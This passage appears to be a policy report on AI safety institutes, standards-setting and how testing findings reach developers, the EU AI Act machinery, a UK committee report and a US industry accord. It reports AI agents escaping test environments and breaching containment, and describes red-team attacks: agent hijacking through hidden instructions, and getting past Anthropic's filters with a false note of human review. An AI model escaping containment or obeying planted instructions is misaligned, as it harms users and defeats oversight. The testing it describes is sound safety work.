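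Fairness may be an unusually hard case, and ETSI moved much faster on cyber security. But ETSI's standard sets out general principles and leaves the test methods to other documents, which is close to what Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

The details of a standard often decide which models pass. A standard might require developers to show that a model resists misuse but leave the choice of benchmark to an industry group, some of whose members might sell the models being tested. A model like GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none that left the purpose unstated, could then pass or fail depending on which kind of request the group chose.

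This is a good objection to handing over the details without conditions, but benchmarks written by SC 42 itself would be out of date before the final vote. The standard could instead require the body that writes the specification to publish its reasons and its members' interests, and require a public institute to check the test. Institutes and standards bodies would have to cooperate more closely for that to work. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak, whereas MLCommons has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC AI committees. A similar liaison would take an institute little more than some staff time.

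### Three groups of countries

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* asks which countries should work together, and rates three groups:

| Group | Speed and flexibility | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all US-aligned | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
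| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The first group's high rating for speed now looks optimistic. The Network, which has largely the same members, finished its first joint guidance 20 months after its first meeting. That is longer than ISO's shortest schedule, even though the Network did not need a formal international ballot. The comparison is a little unfair because the Network's members were also running joint tests during those months, but even a small group of allies has to find staff and agree on a text.

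The case for the second group is that rules agreed by the two leading AI powers would spread to other countries. But the US centre looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, so it would be a politically awkward partner for a Chinese laboratory. Chinese and American experts already take part in ISO and IEC, so they can work there on a modest subject such as incident plans without first negotiating a new forum.

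SC 42 has a low rating for expertise, but its expertise is easier to improve than its speed. Its members are general standards organisations, which can nominate specialists from the institutes. The three groups can also work in sequence. For example, a few institutes could write and test a text together, then submit it to SC 42 for a wider vote. They would need to consult other countries while the text was still easy to change, or those countries would have good reason to vote against it.

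### Who sits on the committees

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that civil society groups, small companies and countries in the Global South had too little part in standards work. The main reasons are money and time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to get comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid experts from large technology companies, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts, who struggle to find five hours a week.

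A large company can also place staff on several countries' national committees. Each country has one vote at ISO, so the company may influence many votes without having one itself. However, some of the most important developers hardly take part. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent, since it has no tradition of standards work and does not need an ISO standard for its products to function.

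Academics also have little career incentive to work on standards, because universities reward publications and a standard normally appears without its authors' names. A researcher who spends three years improving one clause may have nothing to show a promotion committee. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies give academics credit similar to citations for their contributions. They also recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South.

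The grants would not need to be large. Suppose a university charges £16,000 a year for one day a week of a researcher's time, and travel costs another £6,000 a year (both figures are invented but plausible). Ten researchers would cost £660,000 over three years, a little more than three of UK AISI's largest systemic safety grants. The length of the funding matters more than the amount. If people take 18 months to learn the process, a one-year grant ends before they can contribute much.

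More participants can also slow a committee down. Interviewees complained that people who attended only occasionally reopened questions the others had nearly settled. Longer grants would also help with this, because the same person could attend throughout. Public comment rounds such as NIST's are cheaper, but some civil society groups doubt that comments give them real influence, since the people at the meetings decide what to do with them.

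### Finding out whether a standard works

Publishing a standard does not show that it has achieved anything. Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, quotes NIST's own observation that most standards bodies do not track the effects of their standards. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, the final version of that paper, proposes a "theory of change", which sets out in advance how a piece of work should lead to its goal. For EN 304 223, it might look like this:

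| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The British code and the experts' time |
| Activities | Drafting, comments and votes |
| Output | The published standard |
| Outcome | Companies secure their AI systems as it requires |
| Goal | Fewer successful attacks |

The evaluator collects evidence for each link, so a failure is easier to explain. If few companies adopt the standard, the text may be too complicated or may have arrived too late. If many adopt it and attacks continue as before, the requirements may be wrong. Lane suggests measuring adoption through downloads, purchases, citations and surveys. Growth in the number of businesses that certify compliance is another sign of adoption.

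The evaluator also has to estimate what would have happened without the standard. One method, called difference in differences, compares the change among companies that adopted it with the change among similar companies that did not. Here are some invented figures for successful attacks per 100 companies:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the standard | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Did not adopt it | 12 | 24 | +12 |

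Attacks rose by about six per 100 companies among those that adopted the standard and by 12 per 100 among the others. If the adopters would otherwise have seen the same rise as the others, the standard prevented about six attacks per 100 companies.

That assumption is weak because companies that volunteer for a security standard are probably more careful than the rest and might have coped better anyway. Lane warns about this self-selection. An evaluator could reduce it by comparing companies that adopted the standard early with similar ones that planned to adopt it later. Sometimes the right comparison is with companies that follow a different standard, since few companies have no security rules at all.

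Lane acknowledges that this approach is well tested in fields such as development economics but that nobody has applied it to AI standards or to standards in general. Full evaluations can be expensive, and the effects may take years to appear, but drawing up the chain is cheap and can stop a weak project early. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, Lane said that people who simply ask for standards will get a lot of them, but that this does not mean anyone will adopt them.

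EN 304 223 would be a good first subject because it has a clear starting date and companies will probably adopt it at different times. An evaluator should survey companies soon, since their earlier security practices will be much harder to reconstruct once most companies have changed them.

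## Bringing the research to developers, ministers and legislators

An institute without legal powers needs other people to act on its findings. Engineers can fix a fault, officials can refuse to buy a product, and legislators can change the law. It is fairly easy to show that these people received a finding, but much harder to show that it changed their decisions. The best evidence is a specific change made soon after the finding by someone who cites it as the reason.

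### Security fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest case is from September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits joint tests by the US centre and UK AISI with "concrete security improvements" at both companies.

OpenAI reported that the American testers attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user, and found two new software weaknesses. They combined these with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combination let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. UK AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse and sent it more than a dozen reports.

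The testers got past Anthropic's filters that block dangerous requests. In one attack, they added a false note saying that a person had already reviewed the conversation. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

These fixes were mostly due to the tests. Everyone involved had a reason to describe the work favourably, since the US centre had just received a new mandate and the companies wanted to look cooperative, but that doesn't explain why a company closed a specific hole a day after hearing about it. It is less clear how long the holes would have stayed open without the tests, because both companies also have their own testers.

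This was one of many cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Companies give up little by making such fixes, though. A delayed launch would have been stronger evidence of influence, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in 2025 that the tests had delayed one.

### Testing what agencies buy

The US centre can also influence companies through government spending. In early 2026, it reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency. According to NIST, the agreement covers evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models.

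Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant to read benefit claims. A test might show that a claimant can hijack the assistant by hiding an instruction in an uploaded letter. If the agency learns this before signing a contract, it can insist on a fix or choose another supplier. A year later, when its staff depend on the assistant, it has much less bargaining power.

So far there is little evidence that the agreement has changed what any agency buys. NIST's list of the centre's updates up to late November includes the agreement but no case of an agency rejecting a product because of a test. Agencies may not publicise such decisions, so outsiders would do better to look for security tests in published tenders.

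Purchasing also gives politicians an easy way to add tests of their own. A July 2025 presidential order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Testers will find it much harder to show that a model is neutral than to show that an attack works.

### The EU code of practice

In Europe, research has gone into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has some legal weight. The code, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

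The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Their developers must assess four dangers: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

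These four dangers are close to what the institutes test for. That suggests the institutes influenced the code, but their findings are hard to separate from the opinions of a small group of experts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, led one of the code's drafting groups while chairing the *International AI Safety Report*.

Research also affects how people interpret the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The study compares this division of responsibilities with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. A company that follows the checklist will probably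 find it easier to answer the AI Office's questions, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Act also gives outside scientists a formal way to warn of risks. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts, most of them academics, to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's nominated chair, and its members include Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn.

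According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A model can meet those conditions either because its training exceeded the Act's computing threshold or because it matches the capabilities or impact of models above the threshold. The panel could therefore alert the Office to a small, efficient model that falls below the threshold.

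The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. **Prepare.** Members can start work on an alert without waiting for a request.
2. **Vote.** A simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 of the 60.
3. **Assess.** The AI Office has two weeks from the day it receives a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel replies.
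4. **Act or close.** The AI Office can start using its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the developer. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The panel depends heavily on the AI Office, which it is supposed to alert. The office helps run the panel's secretariat and decides what happens to each alert. If members need a developer's documents for a task, at least 20 of them must support the request, and the office can still refuse it. Experts are paid for tasks the office requests, so anyone who prepares an alert on their own initiative may not be paid.

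There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November 2026 meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention one. This is only weak evidence that none was issued, because the publication rules cover the panel's opinions and recommendations but do not explicitly mention alerts.

The panel has influenced enforcement in a less dramatic way. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, then contributed questions to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether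 the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The panel probably wasn't the reason the AI Office decided to ask about these incidents, since they were already front-page news.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of the EU's AI rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. If it covers little of what happens inside a laboratory before release, the AI Office may have nothing to enforce even when an institute finds evidence of danger at that stage.

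### Ten gaps in British law

British ministers have used UK AISI's work mainly to explain the problem to Parliament, as Narayan did in September. MPs also get impartial research from the Commons Library, which published a briefing on 12 October. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) points out that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The next day, the Commons business committee began an inquiry by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned four AI companies, and finally UK AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

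The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks later, on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The illustrations in the table's right-hand column are not the committee's own.

| Gap | Illustration |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | UK AISI can measure uplift, but nobody has decided how much is too much |
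| No statutory access to models | Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from British testers |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The public may have only a developer's account of its own tests |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Agents escaped from test environments inside AI companies |
| No safety evidence required before release | A developer can launch first and publish its evidence later |
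| No duty to report incidents | Outsiders rely on companies to disclose escapes |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A minister who receives an alarming test result can only ask for a delay |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A victim of an agent's attack may not know whom to sue |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An engineer who reports a danger may lose a career |

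The committee does not think one law can close all ten gaps, so it proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The convention matters because most developers of the most advanced models are American or Chinese. The committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

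UK AISI's research helped the committee, but the incidents probably did more to make it act. The committee opened its inquiry after resignations and warnings from whistleblowers, and its report cites agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. It is too early to credit anyone with a change in the law. The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so a response is due by 18 January 2027, and none seems to have appeared by early December. Ministers were already considering rules on reporting incidents, which would address one of the gaps.

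### Should UK AISI become a regulator?

The committee says UK AISI "is not a regulator" and wants ministers who answer to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. Other MPs and peers want a new body to regulate AI. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as such calls grow.

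There are good reasons to keep the institute out of regulation, besides the risk that developers would become less candid. A regulator has to treat companies consistently and defend its decisions in court, so it cannot easily change a test every few weeks. UK AISI has to change its tests that often because models become too capable for them. A regulator that had approved a model would also have a reason to play down a danger it found later, since the finding would make the approval look careless. Britain separates these jobs in aviation, where one body investigates accidents without assigning blame and another regulates airlines.

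Another reason is the risk of overstretching the institute's technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its most critical asset. They suggest that the institute instead help private testing firms become trusted suppliers, which the national accreditation service could then certify. They also think it could act as a neutral mediator in technical disputes, because it belongs to neither AI superpower. These roles would still widen its mandate, but without making it responsible for punishing anyone.

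However, a separate regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and would probably try to hire them from UK AISI. With two bodies, each can also assume that the other is dealing with a problem. And an institute that can only advise may be unable to stop a developer from releasing a model that the institute considers dangerous.

It would probably be best to leave the testing with UK AISI and give the legal powers to a separate regulator. The regulator could require a developer to supply a model, UK AISI could test it, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons if it did nothing about a serious finding. This resembles the European division between a scientific panel and the AI Office, except that the British advisers would have their own laboratory.

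### The American Accord

The United States has so far relied on companies' promises rather than new legal duties. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

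The Accord slightly resembles the European commitment on risk responsibilities, but the White House did not necessarily copy it. Banks have long divided responsibility in a similar way among managers who own a risk, specialists who monitor it and auditors who check both.

Five days later, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which is meant to put the Accord into practice. Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

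In a self-regulatory organisation, companies write rules for their own industry and check that members follow them. Clayton knows the idea from finance, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, can fine or expel its members. It works partly because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and because the SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules. An AI version without mandatory membership and government supervision would be much weaker, since a developer that disliked a rule could leave.

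Such a body could still be useful, because engineers at the companies know which controls are practical and could update a rule faster than Congress or an international standards committee. But six large firms might write rules that suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. An outsider should check who chooses the external auditors, whether the auditors publish their findings, and whether anyone outside the industry can reject a rule.

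The US centre's role under the Accord is unclear. NIST's list of the centre's updates up to late November doesn't mention one. The centre continues to assess models and publish guidance, including the October practices on incidents. It could supply auditors' test methods and repeat some of their tests, which would be valuable because auditors paid by companies have an incentive to be lenient. Without such a role, the centre may become a technical adviser whose work the Force can use or ignore.

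There is also no public evidence that a particular finding from the centre led to the Accord. The companies signed it after a summer of incidents, so public alarm is at least as good an explanation.

### How advice fails, and how to tell

Findings often arrive late. UK AISI made its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks in February 2026 and published it in May, and Narayan gave it to Parliament in September. If the trend had merely continued, the length of tasks that models could complete would have grown by this factor in the seven months between the estimate and the statement:

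**2^(7 / 4.7) ≈ 2.8**

Narayan did add that the newest models were well ahead of the trend. A growth rate also stays accurate longer than a score, so the delay did less harm than it would have done to a claim about what the best model could do. Anyone can check for this problem by comparing three dates: when the institute ran the test, when the decision-maker received the result, and when the decision was made. If the decision came before the test, the research can only have served to justify it.

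Secret advice is harder to judge. The EU panel's secretariat can withhold opinions that would reveal trade secrets or the Union's strategic interests, and American agencies test some models in classified settings. But a government can usually publish the question it asked, the date of the answer and whether it followed the advice. Legislators with security clearance could read the rest. If a minister cites expert advice to justify a decision but will not disclose even those facts, outsiders should give the advice little weight.

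Officials or researchers may also distort research to support a policy. They rarely need to falsify anything, because they can choose which model to test, omit an inconvenient result or overstate the findings in a summary. An outsider can compare the summary with the full results, and doing so reveals the overstatement in UK AISI's summary of its fraud study. It also helps to check whether the testers chose their benchmarks in advance and whether a second institute got a similar result.

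Conflicts of interest are another reason for closer checks. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah calls this "a clear conflict of interest" and asks what protects the commercially valuable information that ARIA receives. She does not allege that Clifford influenced a grant, but ARIA's AI funding will be harder to trust if he keeps both roles.

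Finally, governments can ignore advice. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the science committee reported in 2024 that the British institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, and called on the next government to name any developer that had refused. More than two years later, the business committee found that Britain still had no legal right of access. Ministers may have considered such a right and decided that it would lose them the companies' goodwill, which would be a defensible choice if they explained it. The government's reply to the ten gaps will help to show whether they considered the advice or ignored it. If the reply accepts a recommendation and gives a date for a bill, Parliament can check a year later whether the government has acted. If it only welcomes the committee's work, probably nothing will change.
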